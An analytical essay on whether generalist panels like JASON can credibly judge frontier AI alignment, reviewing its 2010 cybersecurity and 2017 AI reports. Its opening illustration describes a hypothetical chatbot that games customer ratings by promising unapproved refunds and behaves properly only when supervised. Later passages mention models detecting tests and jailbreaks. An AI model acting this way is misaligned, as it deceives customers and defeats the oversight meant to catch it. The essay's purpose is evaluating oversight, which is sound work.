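# Can generalist scientific reviewers credibly judge frontier AI alignment questions?

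## How does JASON study a field its members do not already know?

JASON is an independent group of scientists, most of them university professors, who do technical studies for US government agencies. About twenty atomic physicists, mostly theorists, founded it in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 people with top-secret clearances who spend six weeks every summer together in La Jolla, California. They choose their own members. Around 2002 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, then the source of nearly half of JASON's budget, directed the group to admit three particular people. JASON refused and lost the contract.

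Few members admit to belonging, which may be why the head counts differ. In 2019 *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the watchdog group POGO, put the membership at about 40, with 12 to 15 reports a year, while WAMC's radio story *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* gave about 60. The subjects vary widely. *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, the Federation of American Scientists' online selection of unclassified studies, covers plutonium ageing, wind farms that interfere with radar, and whales that beach themselves after naval sonar exercises. The newest study there dates from January 2022.

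The alignment of frontier AI models would be a new subject for such a group. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to answer complaints and rewards it for high customer ratings. Customers give five stars when promised a refund, so the chatbot learns to promise refunds that nobody has approved. Suppose it also learns to recognise the conversations that a supervisor reads, and follows the shop's policy in those. The shop wanted honest service but has a chatbot that pursues high ratings, and the supervisor's checks will not reveal the problem.

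The people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that built it, so an outside panel of able scientists is appealing. Most of the panel would be generalist reviewers, meaning scientists of proven ability who judge work in a field where they have not done research. Specialists here means researchers who work on alignment itself. JASON is a useful case because it has often had to study and judge fields that most of its members had never worked in, and because two such studies, on cybersecurity and on AI, are documented well enough to follow from start to finish.

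### The sponsor's questions

A study starts when a government agency, the sponsor, submits written questions. According to Finkbeiner, JASON accepts only questions that are "well defined, specific, answerable and useful" and that have technical answers, built from equations and first principles. The group stays out of policy. Its incoming head in 2011, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, planned to warn sponsors that the members did not think they could usefully do social science. He also planned to reduce each member's expertise to keywords and ask the regular sponsors which keywords they needed most, so some matching of people to problems happens before any study begins.

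For *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010), the Department of Defense asked JASON whether cybersecurity "can become or should be a science", and what to do in either case. It attached nine questions, including whether cyberspace has "laws of nature" and whether small, controlled experiments could scale up to the whole Internet. JASON called the question about scaling up premature.

The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He wanted to know how close the field had come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. JASON considered four nominally yes-or-no questions. The last, which is close to what people now call alignment, was whether anyone could verify and control such systems well enough "to ensure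 that these systems do what we want them to do." JASON answered that the means of verification were immature.

Neither list quite meets the standard Finkbeiner describes. Part of that last question, "Can we trust these agents to perform correctly?", is hardly well defined. In practice, JASON seems to accept loose questions and make them more precise while answering them.

### The briefings

JASON members next hear from briefers, outside experts who present to the study. *JASON 2010 Summer Study on the Science of Cybersecurity*, a page on the website of SoS-VO, a network of security researchers, gives the agenda for the 2010 study. On Monday 28 June, two JASON members introduced the study, and Steven King of the Defense Department gave the first talk, "Cyber Security — Is Science Possible?" Seventeen more sessions followed, ending on Wednesday afternoon. Ron Rivest of MIT spoke on cryptography,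 Stephanie Forrest on parallels with biology, Gerard Holzmann on the analysis of protocols, and John Chuang on economics. Peter Galison of Harvard closed with a philosophical perspective. One session, on current threats, was classified. Almost every talk lasted an hour, including discussion, so the briefings took about eighteen hours in total.

The AI study followed much the same pattern six years later, with the sponsor's own people speaking first and outside experts after them.

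| | Cybersecurity study | AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's questions | 9 | 4 |
| Briefings | 28–30 June 2010 | 27–28 June and 6 July 2016 |
| Briefers | 19 | 17 |
| from universities | 10 | 9 |
| from government agencies and laboratories | 8 | 7 |
| from companies | 1 | 1 |
| Report | 19 November 2010 | January 2017 |

JASON described the AI briefings as unclassified and "largely from the academic community", and said nobody had briefed the group on the Defense Department's own development programmes. Peter Norvig of Google was the only speaker from a company. That is little industry input for a report that found cutting-edge research was increasingly possible only at large organisations with big datasets and many processors.

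In the acknowledgements, JASON also thanked David Han, who worked for the sponsor, for arranging the briefings, and wrote that the briefers' views "shaped the perspective of this report". This matters for any copy of the model because a sponsor who arranges the speakers has a good deal of influence over what the group hears, even though the group is free to disagree with it.

### Reading, calculation and the report

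After the briefings the members read, calculate and argue. They have less time for each study than "six weeks" suggests. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*, written soon after the break with DARPA, reports that Steven Koonin, then the group's spokesman, counted about 15 studies on hand for a session that ran from mid-June to early August. If 30 to 40 members each work six weeks and divide their time evenly among 15 studies, each study gets 12 to 16 weeks of one person's work. This rough estimate is probably high, since Finkbeiner reports that some members come for only four days a week, or only for certain studies. Members dislike this part-time attendance because they think the value of the work lies in long face-to-face arguments.

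The AI report shows what they do with the time. Its chapter on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets, draws heavily on two textbooks: *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* by Michael Nielsen, and *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. An appendix then derives back-propagation, the procedure that trains such networks, starting from a single artificial neuron. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one neuron influences the next. If E is the network's error and η the size of the learning step, each weight w changes by

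δw = −η ∂E/∂w

In a chain with one neuron per layer, the change that training makes to an early weight contains a factor f′(z)·w for every later layer. Here z is the input to that layer's neuron, w is the weight on it, and f is the function that turns the input into an output. For the S-shaped f of early networks, f′(z) is at most 0.25. With weights of about 1, five later layers shrink the change by a factor of at least 4⁵, or roughly a thousand, so early layers learn far more slowly than late ones. Specialists call this the vanishing gradient problem. A physicist who knows calculus and linear algebra can follow this argument in an afternoon.

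The appendix shows the method at its best, tracing a real difficulty in the field to a product of small numbers. The derivation is Nielsen's, as JASON acknowledged, so the appendix is good evidence that the members could learn the material, but it provides no evidence that they could have found a mistake in it.

The cybersecurity report has a similar exercise. One of its two longest discussions concerns model checking, in which a program searches a simplified description of a system for states that break a stated rule. JASON applied the technique to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a 1978 scheme by which two computers prove their identities to each other. It used Spin, a tool whose manual Holzmann, one of the briefers, had written. The reference list includes a 1996 paper that had already shown how to break and repair the protocol. The other long discussion took up Forrest's subject, the analogy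 between computer security and the immune system. Briefers had thus brought both topics to La Jolla, but JASON judged it premature to build a science on the immune-system analogy.

The cybersecurity report is dated about twenty weeks after the last briefing, and the AI report appeared about six months after its last briefing. Both were published under JASON's name alone, so a reader cannot tell who wrote each chapter or whether that person was new to the subject.

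### Two assumptions

That anonymity hides the fact that "generalist" describes the panel as a whole but not every member. Peter Weinberger, who opened the cybersecurity study with Dan Meiron, was a computer scientist. Finkbeiner writes that JASON had computer scientists among its members by the end of the 1980s, and that by 2011 only half the members were physicists. A JASON study of computing therefore includes some members who already know the field and others who have to learn it.

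The method still assumes that a strong scientist can learn the basic reasoning of a new field in a few weeks, and that briefers can supply what the textbooks leave out, such as which results people in the field trust and which experiments failed without being reported. The appendix on back-propagation supports the first assumption, at least for a field that rests on mathematics the members already know. The second is harder to check, because a panel that has missed some unwritten knowledge usually won't realize it.

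JASON's conduct suggests that it never fully trusted quick study of a new field. When it began working regularly on biological weapons in the 1990s, it recruited biologists and ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. Joyce had been a member for 14 years when he became its head, and he thought it took about that long to know "who's on the chess board".

JASON's best-known successes were in fields its members already knew. In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which allowed President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The group had by then worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and its founders had built the bomb or studied under people who had. Its study of a rail gun for the army dealt with a physics problem. JASON found that making one small enough for a tank "would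 require too many miracles", and the Pentagon then dropped the weapon. JASON's work on computing, health data and the statistics of privacy is a better guide to how it would handle alignment.

### Access to the model, and four tests

In both computing studies, JASON judged the state of a research field, for which talks, papers and textbooks may be enough. Judging whether a particular AI model is aligned requires access to the model. With black-box access, reviewers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They could pose as angry customers to see whether the shop's chatbot offers refunds, but a chatbot that recognises inspectors would pass this check. With white-box access, reviewers can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it works for signs that it distinguishes inspectors from customers.

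A panel's judgement deserves credit, on alignment or anything else, to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. The reviewers understand the evidence correctly. In the chatbot case they would have to see that good behaviour in supervised conversations is weak evidence about the unsupervised ones. An accurate summary of a textbook is the easy version of this test. Reading a new and disputed result correctly is the hard one.

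2. They find errors that specialists missed. A panel that understands everything and catches nothing has added only its reputation. JASON has caught errors in physics: when intelligence officials asked in 2008 about military uses of high-frequency gravitational waves, it replied, in the summary that FAS reproduces, that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong".

3. They state a degree of confidence that later proves warranted. This includes knowing when to decline. The Navy once wanted a sonar signal that would spare whales, and JASON answered that nobody yet understood the injuries well enough to design one. Scoring the group over many studies is difficult, however. Finkbeiner found that it does not formally track what becomes of its advice, and that between half and three-quarters of its studies are classified.

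4. They can check claims without relying on the party they are judging. On nuclear weapons JASON's clearances go a long way, because the government owns the weapons and the data and can open both to the members. A clearance gives nobody the right to examine a private company's model. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the developer would hold the weights, run most of the experiments and employ many of the best-informed briefers.

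## How well has JASON's 2010 study of cybersecurity held up?

JASON's main judgements about cybersecurity still look sound, but specialists had already made most of them. It also isn't clear that the research centres JASON recommended have made the field more scientific.

The Defense Department had written in its request that cybersecurity "does not have a firm scientific basis" and had become an arms race. JASON replied that "There is a science of cyber-security", but that it does not resemble physics. People built every part of the digital world, and attackers change their methods when defences improve, so JASON found no intrinsic "laws of nature" in the subject like the fixed laws physicists study. It described an applied science that draws on the mathematics of computing, and compared it with medicine, economics and agriculture, where farmers must keep breeding tougher crops because the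 pests come back.

JASON was more critical of the field's experiments. Researchers had no accepted way of reporting them, and repeatability was "not a central criterion for publication". This was partly because threats changed quickly, and researchers who had already moved on to the next one saw no point in testing an old machine against last year's malicious software. JASON gave the highest priority to shared experimental protocols that would define the starting conditions, the threats allowed and the meaning of "secure" in each experiment. It also wanted research centres that brought together universities, industry, national laboratories and the Defense Department.

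### Why metrics miss new attacks

The sponsor had asked for metrics to show how secure a system is. JASON thought engineers could build useful ones from successful attacks, recovery times, unusual network traffic or missing software updates. But these metrics don't capture attacks that nobody has seen, so JASON concluded that nobody can "definitively measure a level of security" for a system in general use.

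If a company's network blocks all 500 attacks in a standard test, it scores 100 per cent, even if an attacker already has another method that would work. The result is still useful because many new attacks resemble old ones, but a deliberate attacker will look for one that doesn't.

Metrics also age, and JASON showed this with a calculation. Early versions of the Unix operating system allowed passwords of up to eight characters, which gives about 2⁵³ possibilities. One processor core of 2010 could try about 2²⁵ guesses a second, so a thousand cores would need

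2⁵³ ÷ (2²⁵ × 1,000) ≈ 268,000 seconds

or about three days, to try them all. The passwords had not changed since the 1970s, but the attackers' computers had. JASON's advice was to keep revising the metrics while also keeping the old ones, so that trends stay visible.

### Model checking

The first of the report's two long technical chapters covers model checking, which means automatically searching a simplified description of a system (a model) for states that break a rule.

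JASON's example is the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two computers, here called Alice and Bob, use to prove their identities to each other. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which is the only way to decrypt that message. Apart from the steps that fetch the keys, the protocol has three messages. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted with his public key. Since only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, each should now be sure of the other's identity.

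The protocol looks safe. It fails if Alice ever opens a conversation with a dishonest user, Ivan:

1. Alice sends Ivan her name and number, locked with Ivan's key. Ivan unlocks the message, locks it again with Bob's key and passes it to Bob.
2. Bob thinks Alice has written to him. He replies with both numbers, locked with Alice's key. Ivan cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to her.
3. Alice assumes that the second number is Ivan's and returns it to him, locked with his key. Ivan reads it and sends it on to Bob.

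Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, when he is talking to Ivan. If Bob's reply had also contained his name, Alice would have noticed that it did not come from Ivan and stopped.

The model checker Spin found this flaw in about three hundredths of a second, after storing 282 states. It could do so only because whoever wrote the model let Alice start a conversation with either Bob or Ivan. If the model had let her contact only Bob, Spin would have searched every state and found nothing wrong. So a model checker can discover an attack that no one anticipated, but only if the model includes the kinds of behaviour the attack relies on.

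Size is the other difficulty. For a system with q message queues, each holding up to s messages of m types, JASON gave the number of states as

R = (1 + m + m² + … + mˢ)^q

Two queues that each hold up to three messages of two types have 15², or 225, possible states. Doubling both the number of queues and their capacity gives 127⁴, or about 260 million. Shortcuts make it much easier to check large numbers of states. A briefer told JASON about a check on DEOS, a Honeywell operating system with some 22 million states. An exhaustive search needed 13 gigabytes of memory, while 100 processors searching at random covered every state with 8 megabytes each.

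JASON's enthusiasm for formal methods, the wider family of mathematical techniques for checking programs, has aged well. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) cites several successes, including seL4, a verified operating system core, and miTLS, a verified version of the protocol that protects web traffic. It also reports an emerging view that formal methods are worth their high cost for critical programs of manageable size. seL4 and miTLS relied on computer-checked proofs rather than exhaustive searches of the kind JASON demonstrated. The first seL4 results came out in 2009, before the JASON study, so JASON backed a method that was already working, and there is no sign that its report influenced either project.

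### The immune-system analogy

In the second long chapter, JASON asked whether computer security could borrow from immunology. The body has an innate immune system, which reacts to a fixed list of threats, and an adaptive one, which makes many different detectors at random. T-cells, one type of detector, go through a trial period in which the body destroys those that react too strongly to its own proteins. The survivors can recognise invaders the body has never encountered. Commercial antivirus programs of 2010 worked mostly like the innate system, because they searched for known malicious code.

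JASON drew on the immune system to advise that defences should learn and combine several kinds of detector. It also said they would need a lot of resources, just as the adaptive immune system takes up about one in a hundred human cells.

It still called the analogy premature as a basis for a science, because the two problems differ in ways that matter:

- The body's own proteins stay the same for life, so a detector that is harmless today will be harmless tomorrow. Normal use of a computer keeps changing, and a detector trained on last year's normal use will raise false alarms.
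- Germs evolve without a plan, whereas people who write malicious software study a new defence and set out to beat it.
- The body can kill an infected cell at almost no cost, but most owners of an infected computer want it back.

JASON also saw no pattern in the existing experiments. Each tested one learning method on one set of data, and together they did not show what works or why.

This was a careful answer, though not every reader took it that way. In *JASON*, a post for FAS, Aftergood (2010) wrote that the group had found the analogy "particularly fruitful". The report does contain a page of useful suggestions from biology, but a sponsor who relied on the post would have missed the report's conclusion.

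### What the briefers had already argued

JASON acknowledged that there were "no surprises in this report, nor any particularly deep insights", and that people who knew the field would recognise the main points.

Records of earlier meetings support this. In November 2008 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies gathered 43 researchers in Berkeley to discuss the scientific basis of computer security, as Evans reported in *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security*. According to CPS-VO's *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security Agenda*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider gave the keynote, "Agenda for a Science of Security". Carl Landwehr then chaired a panel on whether such a science existed. CPS-VO's *2008 NSF-IARPA SoS Workshop* includes a talk on whether security can be measured scientifically and one by Stephanie Forrest called "Biology is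 the Science of Security". Schneider, Landwehr and Forrest all briefed JASON nineteen months later.

The sponsor's opening talk resembled the final report even more closely. King (2010), in *Cyber Security*, told JASON that metrics lacked a solid foundation, that researchers gave demonstrations more often than they ran experiments, and that adversaries "actively and creatively seek to violate models and assumptions". He named immunology as a field to learn from and warned that a science of cybersecurity would not solve the whole problem, a caution that JASON repeated.

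Schneider's own contribution was more technical. Some rules, such as "never write outside this area of memory", can be checked on a single run of a program. Checking that a privileged user's commands do not affect what an ordinary user sees requires comparing several runs. Schneider called rules of the second kind hyper-properties and showed that they can express security policies in general. JASON explained the idea clearly and noted that it makes the search for violations larger, but did not develop the idea further.

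The proposal for research centres was second-hand too. JASON endorsed it from an earlier report by IDA, a non-profit institute that advises the government.

JASON's remaining original contributions are mostly advice based on its members' knowledge of how other sciences work. The group suggested independent reviews of the evidence for each defence, like those Cochrane produces in medicine. It also said that the National Cyber Range, a large test network that DARPA was funding, should have been designed after smaller ranges had produced results to guide it. Neither point appears in King's slides.

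JASON's most useful answer may have been its firm "no" on whether cybersecurity has laws of nature. King had only asked whether such laws might exist, and some officials kept hoping for them. A year after JASON's report, a White House council set a goal of developing "a body of laws that apply to real-world settings" within ten years, according to Herley and van Oorschot, who think any search for laws like those of physics will probably be fruitless. Although JASON included many physicists, it had already advised against trying to model the field on physics. Evans (2011), in *A Research Agenda for Scientific Foundations of Security*, also thought it "unlikely" that the field could become a science like physics or chemistry.

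### Did the report lead to the research centres?

The NSA funded centres of roughly the kind JASON wanted, called "lablets". The University of Illinois set up its first in 2011 with $1 million, according to TCIPG, a power grid security project there. SoS-VO's *NSA Science of Security Lablet Activities* dates the NSA's approval of the first research proposals to December 2011. In a larger round in 2014, four universities shared about $8.2 million for the first year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA funds 'science of cybersecurity' research* (2014). A later contract brought the number of lablets to six.

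JASON's report probably gave officials a respected document to cite when they asked for money, which is a smaller effect than changing anybody's mind. The dates are consistent with the report having prompted the programme. In *National Security Agency Announces the Creation of New "Lablets"* (2014), the NSA said it had been building a research community for three years, which puts the start a few months after the report. But the announcement doesn't mention JASON, and Herley and van Oorschot trace the whole initiative to the 2008 workshop, which the NSA had helped to pay for. Two of JASON's nineteen briefers also came from the NSA, so the agency was telling JASON about its plans before JASON advised anyone to adopt them.

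It is unclear whether the centres worked. Herley and van Oorschot found no readily identifiable way in which research labelled "science of security" was more scientific than other security research. They also thought the programme had claimed early success on little evidence. Their review is selective by their own account and stops at 2017, so the research may have improved since. Still, it suggests that JASON underestimated how hard it is to change a field's habits. Roy Maxion, who briefed JASON on experiments, knew of a workshop that had spent three years trying to get authors to state their hypotheses. The organisers achieved almost nothing, because rejecting every paper without a hypothesis would have left them with no papers.

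### The specialists' verdict

Cormac Herley, of Microsoft Research, and Paul van Oorschot, of Carleton University in Ottawa, reviewed the whole effort to make security scientific, including JASON's study. They agree with JASON on several points. They quote its argument about metrics and unseen attacks with approval, and share its concern about weak experiments.

Their main objection is that a mathematical proof gives certainty only about a mathematical object, such as a model of a protocol. Only observation can show whether a real computer matches the model, and no observation can settle that for good. They say that JASON acknowledged a gap between research and practice but failed to highlight this more basic limit.

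Researchers had proved that a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers, was secure. Others then broke that version by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving computer reported errors. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on a model that left out differences in error reports.

The objection is a fair criticism of the chapter on model checking, but it is a little unfair to the report as a whole, because JASON predicted in the immune-system chapter that exact definitions would "not easily translate into quantifiable security and verifiable code". That caveat is missing from the model-checking chapter, where it applies, as if different members had written the two chapters and nobody had reconciled them.

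Some specialists would reject the objection. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk argued in 2007 that no experiment can show that a design is safe from attack, so a formal model is the only way to reason about it. Schneider wanted to widen the definition of science to include such reasoning. Herley and van Oorschot reply that formal reasoning cannot show that a real system is safe either. They seem right, but a proof still helps because engineers can see from it exactly which assumptions to worry about.

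They also take JASON's point about unseen attacks further. People can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack may succeed. So nobody can refute a claim such as "a password needs eight characters to be secure", because that would take a shorter password known to be safe for ever. Defences therefore accumulate, since people can always argue for adding one but can never prove that an old one is unnecessary. JASON had seen that measurements cannot establish safety, but did not notice that this also makes useless precautions hard to remove.

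Herley and van Oorschot (2018) followed up in *Science of Security* by arguing for combining theory and measurement. Their criticism is still taught. Swierzy and Pohl (2025) presented the 2017 paper in *Make Security Scientific Again*, a seminar at the University of Bonn, and remarked that researchers rarely ask whether their work is scientific.

### The study against the four tests

*Understanding the evidence.* JASON mostly passes, with two errors. One is in its account of the flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol. It wrote that Gavin Lowe had understood the flaw earlier, "but in this case it was determined through a computational analysis", which implied that Lowe's analysis was not computational. The title of the Lowe paper in JASON's own reference list ends with "using FDR", and FDR is a model checker. The error is small, but any specialist in protocols would have caught it.

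The other flaw is more serious. After its calculation about passwords, JASON mentioned rules that force people to choose complex ones, and called the social side "very difficult to deal with in terms of any science". Specialists were already studying it scientifically, and Herley and van Oorschot cite two papers from 2010. One showed that when an employer makes people change their passwords, many of the new ones are easy to guess from the old. The other found that a standard formula for password strength poorly predicted how well passwords resist guessing. JASON had calculated how long it takes to try every password, which is a natural problem for physicists, but it would have been more useful to ask which passwords people actually pick. Herley and van Oorschot list human factors among the subjects that the report barely mentions.

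The report contains no clear case of JASON finding an error that specialists had missed. JASON wrote that the disagreements it heard while preparing the report were mostly "differences of emphasis". That is reassuring about the report's accuracy, but a panel that changed specialists' minds would have met more resistance.

JASON's cautious judgments have held up better than its confident ones. It was right to decline to build on the analogy with the immune system, to call one of the sponsor's questions premature, and to admit that it had "no particular advice" on how to turn research into products. Its boldest statement, that a science of cybersecurity exists, has held up less well. Dan Geer, a judge for the NSA's annual prize in the subject, later wrote that the judges' own views of what that science is "vary rather a lot". JASON also expected "significant progress" but gave no date or measure,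 so nobody can score the forecast.

The study easily passes the test of independence. Needham–Schroeder is public and Spin is free, so any reader can repeat the main technical exercise. JASON did depend on its briefers for its choice of topics, since both long chapters follow a briefer's subject. It could check what they said, but it had no easy way to notice topics that nobody had mentioned.

### What carries over to other fields with an adversary

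Some of JASON's conclusions apply wherever an opponent adapts to the test. Good results on known cases are weaker evidence when the opponent has a reason to find cases the test misses. For example, screening athletes for every known drug reveals little about their use of a drug designed last month. The same is true of tax evasion and bank fraud, and something similar would be true of an AI model that can recognise when it is being tested.

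Openness can also help attackers in such fields. JASON described how malware writers could buy the commercial antivirus programs and adjust their code until none of the programs detected it. It concluded that revealing exactly how a working defence operates makes little sense. But it also wanted shared data and repeatable experiments, which need openness, so as a partial answer it proposed doing the open science on test networks and keeping the details of live defences private. Outside reviewers can work with this arrangement when assessing a field, but it works poorly for assessing a particular defence, because the details they need are the ones its owner has most reason to hide.

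JASON's 2010 study did not examine a Defense Department network or declare any particular system safe to use. A mistake would have wasted some research money and a few years. Certifying a system is harder, because reviewers would have to understand its details as well as the general principles, and an attacker would need only one flaw that they had missed.

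## How well has JASON's 2017 report on AI held up?

JASON correctly identified the main weakness of deep learning but underestimated how far the technique would advance. It warned the Defense Department in January 2017 that nobody could say how a neural network would behave on every input, and that is still true of the frontier models of 2026. It also suggested that deep learning might contribute little to AGI. People still disagree about whether any system qualifies as AGI, but nearly all the candidates are deep neural networks.

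In the report's harshest sentence, JASON wrote that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to "most computer scientists". A survey of machine-learning researchers, which closed on the second day of JASON's briefings, suggests that most of them did not hold this view.

If JASON only repeated what the specialists believed, a panel of specialists would have made these mistakes too, but if JASON misreported their views, its own method was at fault.

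### Why neural networks are hard to certify

The report's strongest chapter is its fourth, on engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability, which JASON called the "ilities". JASON borrowed a scheme from a 1990 paper by Mary Shaw, who studied how software development matured. In her scheme, a field starts as a craft, becomes a commercial activity that still relies on trial and error, and only later acquires the science that makes it professional engineering. JASON placed deep learning early in the second stage and argued that the nature of neural networks might keep it from reaching the third.

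JASON's argument starts with the difference between a network's code and its weights. Engineers can write and check the code by ordinary methods. Training produces the millions or billions of weights, which depend on the data, the order in which the computer processed it, and the training procedure. Two networks trained for the same job will have different weights and will probably give different outputs on rare inputs. Engineers can't tell what a network will do by reading its weights, so they can only find out by running it.

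Testing doesn't settle the question, because there are too many possible inputs. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it is a single point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like static. Pictures of animals lie on thin, twisted surfaces within it, and any test set covers only a few scattered points on those surfaces.

JASON illustrated this with a picture of a panda, which a network classified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like noise, at a strength of 0.007. The new picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

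The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, whose explanation needs only one neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone changes every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction, and it moves by

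ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, a neuron with 100 inputs moves by 0.007, which is nothing much. A neuron with three million inputs moves by 210.

JASON's explanation was instead that the surfaces are too strange for anyone to imagine, so there will always be "pockets" where the network goes wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already argued against this. They attributed the errors to networks behaving too much like simple sums, and they found the misleading images in broad, continuous regions rather than fine pockets. JASON also wrote that the added pattern pointed from the panda towards the gibbon, but it pointed away from "panda" and the network happened to land on "gibbon".

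JASON correctly reported the result of a paper it cited but misread the paper's explanation, so it did not quite pass the hard version of the first of the four tests. A specialist would probably have caught the mistake. JASON's practical warning still holds, because under either explanation a network can pass every ordinary test and then fail on a picture that no person would find difficult.

The warning has held up. No developer in 2026 can prove what a frontier model will do on every input, and users still get chatbots to break their own rules by wording a request oddly. JASON advised the Defense Department to test AI systems beyond their expected use to find unexpected weaknesses, and developers now do this routinely, calling it red-teaming. JASON went too far only in calling it "impossible" to really understand how a network works. Researchers have since worked out what some internal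 parts of networks do, though they are far from a full account.

As a remedy, JASON proposed making the network one part of a larger system in which other parts supervise it. Developers now do something similar by running separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Many of those programs are also neural networks, so they have the same weakness as the model they screen.

As with cybersecurity, specialists had raised these problems before JASON did. Two of the chapter's illustrations came from a briefing by Peter Norvig of Google, and JASON cited a 2014 paper on the hidden maintenance costs that machine-learning systems were accumulating. JASON's own contribution was to tell the Defense Department, a very large buyer, that these problems were a reason for caution. The message reached at least some readers, since the Federation of American Scientists, in its summary of the report,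 described the difficulty of validating AI systems as a major obstacle for the department.

### Self-driving cars

JASON wrote in its executive summary that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that they were now "limited less by technology than by policy". It repeated the point in the chapter on deep learning. An official reading this would have concluded that the engineering was nearly done.

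The same official would also have learned from chapter 7, on military uses, that self-driving cars were only then becoming acceptable "in benign environments", after millions of hours on the road. JASON pointed out that a car which steers by lane markings has a problem when snow covers them or roadworks leave two sets, and that it must also cope with careless children and rubbish bins blowing across the road. For military ground vehicles, JASON expected "at least a decade of challenging work".

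Chapter 7 was much closer to the truth. Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only within areas the companies have chosen and tested. JASON's sentence is more accurate for 2026 than it was for 2017, because the law may now be the main obstacle in some places.

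The reason the summary was wrong is also in the chapter on military uses. JASON explained that a commercial product may succeed when it meets 80 per cent of the need, but in many defence uses somebody has to supply the other 20 per cent. Driving is similar, because a self-driving car that handles only four junctions out of five is useless.

JASON therefore understood the problem but still stated the opposite conclusion on the first page of its report. The cybersecurity report had a similar fault. Such faults are easy to fix, but they do damage because busy officials read summaries.

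### Deep learning and general intelligence

JASON wrote that the technologies behind AI's "golden age" might "impact AGI only modestly". Its answers to its sponsor were firmer. When the sponsor asked whether the field had made the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence, JASON replied "Generally speaking, no", because progress continued one domain at a time.

That was a fair description of 2016. Networks that recognised faces could not play Go, and AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol that year, could only play Go. JASON's forecast went wrong partly because JASON listed seven sub-fields of AI and treated AGI as a small part of one of them, knowledge representation and reasoning. It saw fast progress in vision and speech and very little in that sub-field, so it found no sign of a revolution in AGI. But AGI is a goal that researchers in any sub-field might get close to.

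The report contains most of the information needed for a better forecast. In a short passage on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, JASON explained that a language model can be trained by showing the network a sentence word by word and having it predict the next word each time. Developers begin training today's large language models with the same exercise. JASON mentioned translation and answering questions about a sentence as possible uses, but didn't explore the method further.

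The exercise also avoids what JASON called "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to adopting deep learning, the shortage of labelled data. Somebody has to label every picture used to train a network to name animals, but text needs no labels because each word is the correct answer to what follows the words before it. Getting more training examples only requires collecting more text.

JASON also knew that bigger networks trained on more data worked better, and that computing power set the limit. A typical network of 2016 trained for up to two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. JASON noted that doubling both the network and the data would make training take four times as long. By the same rule, a network a hundred times larger with a hundred times the data needs 10,000 times the computing. JASON expected only slow gains from better chip manufacturing and thought most of the improvement would come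 from better designs. Companies found another way, spending far more money to buy chips by the tens of thousands.

JASON could not have known about the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because Google researchers published it in June 2017, five months after the report.

JASON deserves particular credit for a passage about a street scene in which a person walks past an accordion player. It asked whether the passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag, a question no machine of the time could discuss. JASON wrote that there was "no clear, bright line" between what networks could already do and what people thought required general intelligence. It thought it "by no means impossible" that a large enough data set about human behaviour would let deep learning discuss the tip bag plausibly. Anyone can now show such a photograph to a chatbot and get a sensible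 answer. But JASON confined this insight to its own chapter, as it did the one about driving, and never used it to reconsider the claim about AGI.

Specialists in 2016 were not much better at forecasting AI progress. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. They also expected it to take about 34 years for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students. In July 2025, nine years after the survey, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a system that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics contest for school pupils. The Olympiad is a different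 exam, but these results are hard to reconcile with a forecast of 2050.

The specialists' views barely changed in the next few years either. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who answered a similar survey for the first time in late 2019 held much the same beliefs.

### Was modest spending on AGI good advice?

JASON recommended that the Defense Department keep its AGI research "modest" because the area wasn't advancing quickly. That reason no longer holds, but the advice still looks defensible. JASON also told the department to follow and fund the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning, and the progress towards general systems came from these areas. A department that followed both recommendations would have spent little on older approaches to general intelligence and a good deal on neural networks.

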